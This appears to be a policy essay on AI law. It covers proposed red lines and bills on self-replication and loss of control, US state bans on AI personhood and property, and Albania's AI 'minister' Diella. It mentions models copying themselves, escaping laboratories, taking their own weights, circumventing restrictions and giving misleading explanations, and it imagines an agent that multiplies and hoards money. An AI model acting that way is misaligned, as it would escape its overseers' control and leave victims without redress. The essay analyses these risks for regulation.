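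The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments, but its organisers offer examples, including a prohibition on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

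These differences would affect which systems each text covers. Principle 22 depends on what a system's designers intended, so it would not clearly apply to a general-purpose model that worked out how to copy itself without being designed to. It also covers only systems whose growth could be rapid, and gives no figure for "rapid". The Beijing statement depends on what a system can do, so a model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it never had. It requires human "assistance" as well as "approval", so a person would have to take part in the copying and not only agree to it. The example attached to the Global Call also depends on ability but does not require assistance.

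A rule based on whether a system can copy itself suits people who think the first uncontrolled copy might be impossible to recall. But researchers have already reported models copying themselves in experiments. If the reports are right, the strictest wording of such a rule would forbid systems that anyone can already download. A rule that penalises people for making or allowing an unapproved copy avoids this problem, but it takes effect only after the first copy exists.

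The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, neither bans self-replication nor requires a license for it. The code lists self-replication among the things that could cause people to lose control of a model. Companies that sign it agree to assess that risk in their most powerful models and keep it at an acceptable level. They may still build a model that can replicate if they can justify the remaining risk.

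### What the federal bills would cover

Most federal proposals in the United States concern capabilities other than self-replication, even where their supporters speak of machines escaping control. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, mentions self-replication, but only as a subject for study. The bill would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part before deploying such a system or be fined at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would have to analyse behaviours including "self-replication capabilities", weaponisation and scheming, and recommend licensing requirements. The programme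 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario would cover most unwanted copying, even though it does not mention copying, because it includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. But an agent whose programmer told it to spread would be operating as intended. The threshold of 10^26 operations would also exempt smaller open models, which are easier to copy and which more people can run at home.

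Replication is more prominent in Brad Sherman's House bill. His office says in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that the bill would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology into ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication, self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation, and to prevent them. It would not prohibit anyone from building such a system. The measure is modest but useful, since a ban or a licence would need some way to detect copying.

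The bill with the harshest penalties, unveiled by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September 2026, is about superintelligence. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, but does not mention replication. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

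Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act also focuses on self-improvement. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a ban on models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models and add controls to stop them from escaping laboratories and roaming the internet. These controls are the part of the bill most relevant to replication, because a model that escapes a laboratory has probably copied itself elsewhere.

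Two other House bills address steps that could lead to an AI system copying itself. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large providers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Its definition of loss of control includes a system gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights, which an agent would need to make a full copy of itself. The law would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a covered system, and a company's kill switch would not stop a copy that had left its servers. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts the unauthorised removal of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", whoever removes them.

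Self-improvement and self-replication overlap, but a law against one can easily fail to cover the other. The agent in the example makes thousands of copies without improving, while a model that designs a better successor in a company's laboratory may never leave its original servers. Of the federal proposals, Khanna's controls on escape and Lieu's clause on model weights would do the most to limit copying from a large laboratory. Neither is aimed at a hobbyist who releases a small open model with instructions to spread.

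### When a definition catches existing systems

Critics of the Sanders-Casar bill have focused on its definitions. Del Schlangen pointed out in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill would outlaw superintelligence and also any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even internally. One of the six is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it.

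Schlangen compared this with the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The second ability is also on the list. He concluded that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would ban systems that companies already use. He added that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, and that its criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

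The definition of superintelligence has a similar problem. In Sanders and Casar's summary, it includes systems that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many people would say current models already qualify. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines the term more narrowly. A system must be able to operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed humans across most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could defeat human control, or be easy to modify so that it can do all three.

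Sanders and Casar could reply that they intend to cover existing systems. They think companies have already lost control of some of them, and their summary provides for the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that some systems already have them. That position is coherent for a pause but much harder to defend for a criminal offence, because an engineer cannot tell in advance when helping with research becomes "greatly" accelerating it. The bill is also unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" against self-improvement alone. Because that bill would cover nothing else, it would need a clearer definition of self-improvement.

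A law on replication could fail in the same way. If it covered any system with the capacity to copy itself, it would apply to almost every agent that can type commands into a computer, since copying files is one of the simplest things such an agent can do. If it covered any characteristic that "could lead to" replication, it might include the ability to rent a server. Drafters can avoid this by describing an event instead of a capacity. For example, they could make it an offence to release an agent knowing that it will start lasting copies of itself that no person has approved.

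### Routine copying and useful factories

Even a law about replication events would have to allow routine copying by AI agents as well as by cloud services. Agents increasingly divide their work among temporary copies. An agent that has to search 10,000 documents may start ten copies of the same model, give each a tenth of the documents and collect the results. No human approves each copy, so a strict reading of the Beijing statement would forbid this practice.

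A statute could distinguish these helpers from the copies that worry people, such as one that opens a separate account and keeps running after its parent's task ends. The helpers run in their owner's account, their owner can cap their number, and they close when the task ends. They have no money of their own and no other account to run in. A helper that runs for six months in its owner's account would be a borderline case, and somebody who wanted to evade the law could describe almost any copy as a helper. But the routine cases are so common and so easy to recognise that an exemption could cover most of them.

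The objection about factories is stronger, because the copying is the benefit, and a law that forbade machines to make machines would give it up. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robots to assemble robots for decades. The RepRap project in Britain designed a cheap 3D printer that could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts, so that one owner could make a machine for another. NASA was interested in a lunar factory because of the same rapid growth that alarms other people. If one factory can become a thousand in ten years, it can provide solar panels or habitats that no government could afford to launch from Earth.

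But existing examples have low closure in the sense that they still rely heavily on people. Fanuc's robots depend on bought components and human orders, and a person has to buy the motors for a RepRap printer and assemble it. A law confined to replication without human supply or approval would be unlikely to affect them. It would start to restrict useful machines when closure became high. A lunar factory with 95% closure would be useful because it needs so little from people, but this would also make it hard to stop. The risk might be worth taking on the Moon, since few people would be near the factory and it would depend on shipments from Earth.

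### A ban, a licence or a quota

A ban suits cases where a mistake would be difficult to reverse and the banned activity has little legitimate use. The clearest example is an agent that copies itself across strangers' computers. A self-sustaining agent that places copies with different hosting firms without human approval is nearly as clear. It is hard to name a benefit that requires this arrangement, because an owner who wants 50 agents can start them directly. The ban would restrict honest users little, though it would not by itself stop a dishonest one.

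Licensing is the better reply to the objection about factories, because an authority could allow a project with conditions. It might require that one essential part come from outside, that the operator keep a working shutdown procedure, or that changes to the design go back for approval. A licence also slows growth, even if the authority never refuses one. If every new copy in the example had to wait 30 days for approval after its parent had saved the $300, there would be 233 agents after twelve 30-day rounds instead of 4,096.

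Requiring approval for each copy would be absurd if copying took seconds, as it does for the agent with 10,000 documents, because officials would either approve everything automatically or bring ordinary computing to a stop. A quota on how many copies may exist at once would work better. The operator could make and delete copies freely below the limit, and nobody would have to decide whether a person or a program started each one. With a quota of ten, the population in the example would stop growing after about 100 days.

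A quota for each operator lets the total number of copies grow with the number of operators. If each may have ten copies, 460 operators may have 4,600, and one person could set up many companies to get a larger allowance. To prevent this, the authority would have to count copies by their ultimate owner, which depends on some form of registration. The right quota would also be hard to choose, because ten lasting agents might be plenty for a shop but far too few for a bank.

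A sensible statute would combine these tools by forbidding lasting copies that no identifiable person has approved, exempting temporary helpers inside an owner's account, and licensing factories or fleets that are meant to reproduce, with a quota in each licence. The quota should depend on how quickly the operator could shut down the whole population. A fleet that doubles every month could have a large quota if its owner can switch it off in an hour. An agent that doubles every two days should have a very small one if its operator, like OpenAI in July 2026, might take two weeks to notice a problem.

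## The case for keeping property and company posts in human hands

A quota on copies works only if an official can find the operator and make that person comply. Supporters of keeping property and company posts in human hands see the same need for a responsible person. If an agent owns its money and manages its own company, a court may find nobody who has to pay for the damage it causes or who can order it to stop. Supporters therefore want the law to assign an agent's earnings and liabilities to a person.

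### Why a person should be answerable

Liability law compensates victims and gives people a reason to be careful, but it does both badly when the only defendant is a machine with little money. Suppose a firm puts $5,000 into an agent that the law treats as a separate person, and the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing $200,000 of damage. A safety check that costs $2,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. The check is worth buying because it prevents $8,000 of expected damage a year (4% of $200,000). But if victims can claim only the agent's own $5,000, the check reduces the firm's expected loss by just $200 (4% of $5,000), so the firm will probably go without it. A victim would then recover at most 2.5% of the loss. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court's judgment has little effect on a defendant who can't pay.

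Law professors interviewed for SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* also worried that legal personhood for AI could let its makers avoid responsibility. Sital Kalantry of Seattle University said that if a self-driving car were a legal person, an injured pedestrian might be unable to hold its manufacturer liable. Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami thought people who build AI programs might argue that they were not responsible for what the programs did.

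Ordinary companies also protect their owners from the company's debts, but they have human directors and managers. A court can order these people to repay money they misused, ban them from running companies and, in serious cases, send them to prison. None of these measures works on an AI agent in the same post. This is the best reason for a separate rule on company posts, since a rule on ownership alone would still let an agent manage other people's money.

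The argument about wealth concerns the longer term. The agent from the earlier example, which earns $400 a month and costs $150 a month to run, has $3,000 left over each year. If it invested that amount each year at 5%, it would have about $628,000 after fifty years, and 10,000 such agents would have more than $6 billion. A person who built up such a fortune would eventually die and leave it to heirs, and a company's shareholders can vote to close it and share out the money. An agent that owned itself would have neither heirs nor shareholders. If the law treated the money as the programmer's, the programmer's children would inherit it and could spend it or switch the agent off.

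This argument is more speculative than the one about harm. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary that opposes the bans, accepts that an AI system might use rights to property, contracts and companies to accumulate wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. It adds that a sufficiently powerful system might do so without legal status. That is probably true of a system that can steal or hide money. But most trade depends on enforceable titles, and an agent without them would find it much harder to own land or a factory than to hold cryptocurrency.

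### What the sponsors say

Lawmakers mostly talk about blame. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, said in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026) that it would stop people from using AI to "claim legal standing or avoid accountability". Public Radio Tulsa reported that he gave the example of a company that blames a car crash on its self-driving software. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, told Evans (2025), in *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*, that courts must be able to find that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported Claggett's bill because he feared that a company could deploy an agent and then disclaim responsibility for the harm the agent did.

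Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat who has requested a bill for Kentucky's 2027 session, is concerned about crime. In LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, she pointed out that the FBI's internet crime centre received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million. Those figures are evidence that criminals use AI. But a fraudster who uses a chatbot is as guilty as one who uses a telephone, and the figures are not evidence that any criminal has escaped punishment by blaming AI.

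Tennessee's sponsors wanted to act before machines took over human roles. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Michele Reneau cited companies that were exploring AI chief executives, while Mark Pody wanted a line between machines and "God-created life". Several sponsors give religious reasons. Claggett also appeals to the doctrine that humans alone bear God's image, and Maynard to the Declaration of Independence's claim that rights come from a creator. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on the bills, lists other motives that have little to do with property, namely child safety and, for the earliest bills, opposition to legal rights for rivers and other natural things. It also doubts, surely correctly, that denying personhood to a chatbot would stop a child from becoming attached to it.

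### Ohio House Bill 469, clause by clause

Claggett introduced House Bill 469 in September 2025. It is the most useful bill to examine because it denies AI legal status and also sets rules on money, company posts and harm. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has twelve sections. The first defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning or problem solving, and that produces outputs by data-driven, rule-based or other computation. It defines an "owner" as any person or company that creates, controls, deploys, operates or otherwise has authority over an AI system, whether or not they bought it.

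No AI system could have any form of legal personhood. The same section declares that AI is not sentient, and another would void any marriage to an AI system.

The bill would bar any AI system from being an officer, director or manager of a corporation, partnership or other legal entity, or holding a "similar role", and would void any such appointment. It does not define "manager". A program that allocates shifts in a warehouse does some of a manager's work, but a court would probably apply the word only to people with formal authority to act for the company.

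The law would not recognise AI systems as capable of owning, controlling or holding title to property, including land, intellectual property, bank accounts and digital assets. This clause would not make it an offence to let an agent spend money.

Under the bill, everything that an AI system generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". This goes further than the ban on AI ownership because it identifies who owns the assets. But one company may develop a system, another deploy it and a third operate it, and the bill does not rank their claims.

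The owner or user who "directed or employed" an AI would be responsible for any direct or indirect harm it caused, even if someone misused it. Read alone, this would impose strict liability. But the next section would require owners to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and failure to do so "may constitute negligence". That provision would add little if owners were already liable however careful they had been, so a court would have to decide whether the legislature meant strict liability or negligence.

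Developers and manufacturers could be liable if a defect in design, construction or instructions caused harm, but not merely because a user misused the system. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself excuse anyone. Developers, manufacturers and owners would have to prioritize safety mechanisms, and owners or developers would have to report incidents that caused death, serious injury or major property damage.

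*The machine's own liability.* An AI system could not be liable for anything, and any attempt to hold it liable would be void.

*Parent companies.* Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", which means they ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners and make the owners pay. The bill would allow this against an AI system's parent company, controlling entity or key stakeholders only if the claimant proved one of three things:

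- somebody intentionally gave a subsidiary or shell company too little money in order to avoid paying for damage;
- somebody used the corporate structure to misrepresent, hide or deflect liability for harm that AI caused;
- the parent or stakeholder directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies as a shield.

Strohacker, the legislature's analyst, summarises this as meaning that parent companies may be liable only in these cases. But the text restricts only claims that rely on piercing the corporate veil. A parent that itself controls the AI system fits the definition of an owner and could be directly liable for harm without any piercing. The section also bars companies from using their other exemptions under Ohio law to evade responsibility for direct harm. It is unclear how these provisions fit together.

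The bill sets no fines or prison terms. It defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that a system's makers did not program or expect, but Strohacker notes that the bill never uses the term again. That leaves a gap, because people will dispute who is to blame for unexpected behaviour.

### An agent with a wallet

Suppose a programmer in Columbus builds a bookkeeping agent on a company's model and lets it find its own customers. Shops pay it in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The money goes into a digital wallet, and only the agent has the secret key needed to spend it. The agent saves $9,000, buys a web address, and registers a limited liability company with itself as manager. Then it deletes a florist's sales records by mistake, which costs the florist $30,000.

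Under House Bill 469, the programmer would own the $9,000 and the web address because the programmer deployed and operated the agent. The company that made the model might be said to have "developed" the system, but it would have a weak claim to money earned by a product it never ran. Legal ownership would not give the programmer the key, though, so if a court ordered the programmer to hand over the $9,000, the programmer might be unable to do so unless the agent cooperated.

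The programmer would also owe the florist $30,000 as the agent's owner, so at least $21,000 would have to come from other savings or insurance. The bill requires no insurance, and a programmer with no savings is as judgment-proof as a machine with no money. If a defect in the model caused the agent to delete the records, the florist might also have a claim against the model's maker.

The programmer could still argue that the florist is responsible, because the bill places responsibility on the owner "or user" who directed or employed the AI, and the florist employed the agent to keep the books. A court would be unlikely to make victims pay for their own injuries on that basis, but the drafters could remove the doubt by providing that a customer is not a user.

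If the programmer had instead run the agent through a company with $1,000 in the bank, the florist could try to reach the programmer's own money in two ways. The florist could argue that the programmer had authority over the agent and was therefore personally an owner, or could try to pierce the corporate veil by proving, for example, that the programmer deliberately underfunded the company. Proving intent is expensive, and many people would give up before spending $20,000 on lawyers to recover $30,000.

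The agent's appointment as manager would be void, and so would any attempt by the florist to hold the agent liable. The sale of bookkeeping services would probably stand. The bill does not void contracts that an agent makes, and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which Ohio adopted in 2000, already lets programs form contracts for the people who use them even if no human reviews the terms. The purchase of the web address would also stand, with the programmer as its owner. This division is sensible because it spares customers from finding that they have no contract. The bill does not settle whether contracts that the agent signed as manager of its company are enforceable, though a court could treat the agent as the company's tool and enforce them.

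### Objections to the definitions

TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, opposed the Ohio bill at a hearing in November 2025. According to Evans, the group complained that the bill's definition of AI could cover any data-driven or rule-based software and called the liability provisions an "existential risk" to developers. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who thought the bill commendable, agreed about the definition and said it would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation.

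The bill's broad definition causes no problems in the sections on status, because nobody wants simple software such as a spellchecker to hold a company post. It matters more in the section on harm, which covers indirect damage from any "recommendation". If a delivery driver followed a faulty GPS route onto a weak bridge, the bill might make the driver or their employer responsible for the damage without any proof of carelessness. Legislators could keep the broad definition for the bans and use a narrower one for liability, perhaps limited to systems that act without a human approving each step.

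TechNet argued that product liability already covers defective design, so a new scheme would only add uncertainty. Scott replied that product liability generally doesn't cover software, because software is not tangible property. If he is right, the bill's clause on developers would either change the law considerably or achieve little, since it applies only "consistent with principles of product liability". Scott also wanted an exemption for open-source developers, who give their code away and could not afford the lawsuits.

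The Missouri Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to Senate Bill 859, which has much the same provisions as Ohio's. The chamber's representative, Jared Hankinson, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that the bill was unclear and would deter investment in the state, according to *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026). He also feared costly litigation if the bill conflicted with President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The bill's sponsor, Mike Moon, said there was no conflict.

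The chamber's strongest point is about unclear language. The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859* begins its definition of AI with the same words as Ohio's, so it has the same problem with ordinary software. The claim about investment is harder to believe without evidence, at least for the clauses on property and company posts, because probably few companies plan to move to Missouri to put an AI on their boards.

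### Where the states stand

Most of the laws and bills only deny AI systems personhood. The bills in Ohio and Missouri also bar them from owning property and holding company posts, and assign their assets to someone else. Wisconsin's AB 959, which AI Frontiers discusses, is another of these broader bills. No state has yet enacted a law this broad.

Tennessee should count as the fourth state to enact a ban, after Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. The legislative log, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, shows in an entry dated 28 April 2026 that the Senate version became Public Chapter 781, after votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate. The law firm Orrick also lists it as law, although The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June 2026.

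Oklahoma's bill passed the House overwhelmingly but stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported, and Maynard said he might bring back some of his ideas. In Missouri, two House bills died when the session ended, according to the tracker Ungovr, and LegiList's *SB 859* lists no action on Moon's bill after its hearing. A committee also put the same provisions into a wider AI bill, according to LegiList's *SB 1012*. In Ohio, Claggett chairs the committee considering his own bill, and he said in News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote. James reported Camuel's request in Kentucky in September 2026.

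| State | Measure | Latest known status | What it does about property and company posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Code section 5-346 | Enacted 2022 | Denies personhood only |
| North Dakota | Definition of "person" | Enacted 2023 | Denies personhood only; Liebman doubts that it is a prohibition at all |
| Utah | Legal personhood statute | Enacted 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 | Denies personhood only |
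| Tennessee | SB 837 / HB 849 | Enacted April 2026 as Public Chapter 781 | Denies personhood only |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Passed House March 2026; stalled in Senate by June 2026 | Would deny personhood only |
| Ohio | HB 469 | In House committee, November 2026 | Would bar both and attribute assets to a responsible person |
| Missouri | SB 859 and similar bills | SB 859 heard 4 March 2026; House bills died at adjournment | Would bar both and attribute assets to people or organisations |
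| South Carolina | Bill using Utah's list | Not enacted by 1 September 2026 | Would deny personhood only |
| Washington | Bill using Utah's list, introduced 2025 | Not enacted by 1 September 2026 | Would deny personhood only |
| Kentucky | Bill request for 2027 | Requested by September 2026 | Would deny personhood only, as described so far |

The narrower laws still affect property indirectly. Tennessee's law consists of a single definition, which excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of any type from the term "person". LegiList's *SB 837* shows that the Senate removed definitions of "life" and "natural person" from the bill. Ownership normally requires a person, so an agent in Tennessee cannot own the $9,000 in its wallet, but the law does not determine who does. A court would have to rely on general property law to find that the money belonged to the programmer, and on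 general liability law to find that the programmer owed the florist.

The law is less certain on company posts. Many states already require a corporation's directors to be human, but the rules for managers of limited liability companies are often looser. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted bans do not address whether non-persons may run a company. Idaho's section, as reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, expressly preserves the legal status of business entities that the state recognised before July 2022. A company in Idaho therefore remains a legal person even if a program makes all its decisions.

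### California's narrower rule

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, addresses liability without mentioning personhood. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the florist sued in California, the programmer could not argue in defense that the agent had decided on its own to delete the records.

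AB 316 leaves every other defence available. The programmer could still offer evidence that a server failure destroyed the records, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the florist was partly at fault for refusing to keep a backup. Nor is the programmer automatically liable, because the florist would still have to prove a claim, for example that the programmer was careless to leave the agent unattended with permission to delete files.

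Foreseeability is the weak point of a rule that bars defendants from arguing "the agent did it by itself". They may still make the similar argument that no reasonable person could have predicted what the agent would do. Courts will have to separate the two arguments, which will become harder as agents do more unexpected things. But as more cases of agents deleting files become known, it will be less convincing to call another deletion unforeseeable.

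AB 316 also avoids the drafting problems in Ohio's bill. A broad definition of AI matters less under it, because a company that sells GPS software loses only a defense it should not have. But the law does not determine who owns a wallet, and it would not stop an agent from accumulating wealth or managing a company.

### Whether liability needs a ban

A ban on AI personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for its sponsors' main purpose, which is to keep people from blaming their machines. AI systems already lack personhood in American law, and AI Frontiers concludes that the bans mainly stop judges from recognising it later. A company that blames its software today has to rely on some other argument, such as that it took reasonable care, and denying personhood does not defeat that argument.

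Making an AI agent a legal person would not automatically protect its owner from liability. A delivery driver is a person, yet the driver's employer usually has to pay for a crash that happens on the job. A legislature could in principle make an agent a person and still hold its owner liable for everything it did. The danger comes from combining personhood with limited liability, because the owner would then not have to pay the agent's debts. Katherine Forrest, a lawyer who advises on AI, told SAN that whether liability passes up to a parent company depends on factors such as whether the companies kept their affairs separate and whether the conduct was within what the parent expected. A statute could settle those questions.

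Froomkin suggested a more practical reform, which is for states to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Some have not, and the liability rules for the two differ greatly. A decision, he said, would make the rules clear for everybody. It would also help the florist far more than declaring that the agent is not a person, which nobody in the case disputes.

A ban has two advantages that AB 316 lacks. It prevents a court from inventing a liability shield before legislators have considered it, although no American court seems close to doing so. And a ban on ownership, if it comes with an attribution rule, prevents machines from holding wealth that no human can claim. People who fear that outcome have a good reason to prefer Ohio's approach to California's, but people who care only about compensation do not. Mandatory insurance, which neither state's measure contains, would serve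 them better because it would pay victims whatever the machine's legal status. If the firm with the $5,000 agent had to carry $200,000 of insurance, an insurer that priced the risk accurately would also charge it about $8,000 a year less for installing the $2,000 safety check.

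## The case for reserving public office for humans

Public officials can tax, license or punish people who never chose to deal with them. People who want to reserve public office for humans argue that anyone with such authority must be someone whom citizens can question, punish and remove.

### Holding an office, deciding and advising

Suppose a transport ministry receives four bids to resurface a road. If an AI system holds the office, its choice of bidder is legally the state's decision, and no human has to approve it. If a human holds the office but the AI decides, the official signs the award for whichever bid the AI selects. If the AI advises, it scores the bids, and the official reads them and sometimes chooses one that the AI didn't rank first.

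The same software could be used in all these arrangements. Whether it advises or decides depends on how the official behaves, which outsiders can't easily see. When a finance director approves every payment that an agent recommends, for example, outsiders can't easily tell whether the director is judging each one.

### Why authority over citizens calls for a person

The main difficulty in basing an AI system's authority on voters' consent is that a company can retrain or replace the model overnight, so the system in office next year may behave quite differently from the one voters chose. Human politicians change their minds too, but nobody can swap one for another without notice. The lack of a direct election is a weaker objection, because ministers and judges usually aren't elected to their posts either. Their authority comes indirectly from politicians whom voters can remove. An AI system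 appointed by an elected prime minister would have the same indirect consent, and one that won an election would have more consent than most ministers.

A better reason is that courts can hold human officials to account, and Albania offers a recent example. In October 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors charged the deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, with violating the equal treatment of bidders for public contracts, according to 24 Chasa's *Конституционният съд на Албания потвърди отстраняването на вицепремиера Балуку* (2026). A special court suspended her from office the next month and barred her from leaving the country. The government appealed to the Constitutional Court, whose judges split four to four. The suspension stood because a tie defeats the appeal under Albanian law, according to Euronews Albania's *Albania’s Constitutional Court rejects government appeal, upholds Balluku’s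 suspension*.

If prosecutors had suspected an AI minister of favouring a bidder, a court could have ordered someone to switch it off. That would have stopped the conduct but punished nobody, and prosecutors would still have had to find the person who set it up to do so. Holding human ministers answerable can also be unfair. Prime Minister Edi Rama complained that removing a minister before trial was unprecedented in democracies. A false accusation could force an innocent minister out of government, a risk that an AI minister would avoid only because there would be nobody to accuse.

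Officials in many countries must also give reasons for their decisions, so that a losing bidder can appeal and a court can check whether the official followed the law. A language model can write fluent reasons for any decision, but in experiments, these explanations have sometimes left out what influenced the model's answer. Officials rationalise too, but a court can question them under oath and compare their answers with their emails. This objection applies mainly to models whose workings nobody can inspect, since a simple published formula may explain a decision better than a human would.

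The most serious danger of putting an AI system in public office is that whoever controls it can govern without the public knowing. The person who chooses its goals, data and updates may hold no office. A businessman who wants to control a human minister has to bribe, threaten or persuade the minister, who can refuse or go to the police, but someone with administrator access to an AI minister only needs to change its settings. The more citizens believe the machine is independent, the less likely they are to look for the person controlling it. An AI adviser poses the same danger to a lesser degree, because the official it advises might notice a change.

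### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella. The name comes from the Albanian word for "sun", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026). Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the national public services website. On 11 September, Rama presented it to his Socialist Party as a minister for public procurement, the process by which the state buys goods and services. He said ministries would gradually hand over decisions on tenders to Diella and that tenders would become free of corruption.

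The legal documents were worded more cautiously. President Bajram Begaj's decree no. 331, dated 12 September 2025, appointed Rama prime minister, and its second article made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the Presidency described this as a specific function given to the prime minister at the winning party's proposal. Decree no. 333, dated 15 September, appointed the cabinet and repeated the arrangement. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* nevertheless described a virtual ministry led by an AI minister, as Rama had.

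The difference between the title and the decrees already showed when parliament debated the new government that month. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported that Rama had to give up some of his speaking time for Diella's video appearance, because the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities. The speech assured deputies that Diella was there to help people, not replace them. According to the Greek news site Dnews, the opposition objected that Diella was neither human nor an Albanian citizen and might bring new forms of corruption. The citizenship objection had a legal basis, since Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible to be a deputy become a minister, and only citizens are eligible. Rama won the vote with 82 of the 140 seats, after which Gazment Bardhi, the leader of the Democratic Party's deputies, threw a copy of the constitution at him.

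In Albania, one fifth of deputies, or 28, can ask the Constitutional Court to review a measure. Bardhi's party gathered 39, who asked the court to strike the passages about Diella from both decrees. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure by decree, which they said only parliament could do. They also argued that he had given the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor the law, and had broken the rules for appointing ministers. The court agreed in November 2025 to hear the case in plenary session and considered it on 26 May 2026.

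### What the court decided

On 8 October 2026, the court rejected the request by a majority without ruling on whether Diella's appointment was constitutional. Article 131 of the constitution lists the kinds of case that the court may hear. Its announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), explains why the challenge did not fit any of three possible kinds:

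- The court can review general rules made by public bodies. The judges found that the passages about Diella had a legal effect only on one individual, the prime minister, and so were not general rules.
- The court can settle disputes over which institution holds a power. The deputies could not start such a case, because they were not a party to any dispute and had not directly lost a power of their own.
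- The court can review whether somebody is eligible for a constitutional office. The judges found that, whatever words the decrees used, there was no actual office-holder whose eligibility they could examine.

The broadcaster ATV accurately reported that the court had not confirmed the appointment's constitutionality and had rejected the request because of limits on its own jurisdiction. In practice the government still won. When the court published its full reasons on 9 November, Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) noted that Diella's appointment and operation remained in force.

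The full decision, quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), describes the virtual minister as a program that is not a natural person, has no legal capacity and cannot act independently. The judges concluded that the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. Oddly, this means the court could have examined the eligibility of a foreigner or a seventeen-year-old if Rama had appointed one, but not that of a program, which could never be eligible. The reasoning is consistent, since a program with no office has no powers to misuse, but it leaves a government free to give the title of minister to something that is not a minister.

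### What the court said about AI in government

The judges also described Diella as a platform for processing data faster and more efficiently in public procurement, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), and said it was neither a minister nor a member of the cabinet. They said it did not qualify as a ministry either, because it had no organisational structure, assets of its own or separate legal responsibility. They added that the use of a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, which belong to the bodies and officials named in the constitution and the law.

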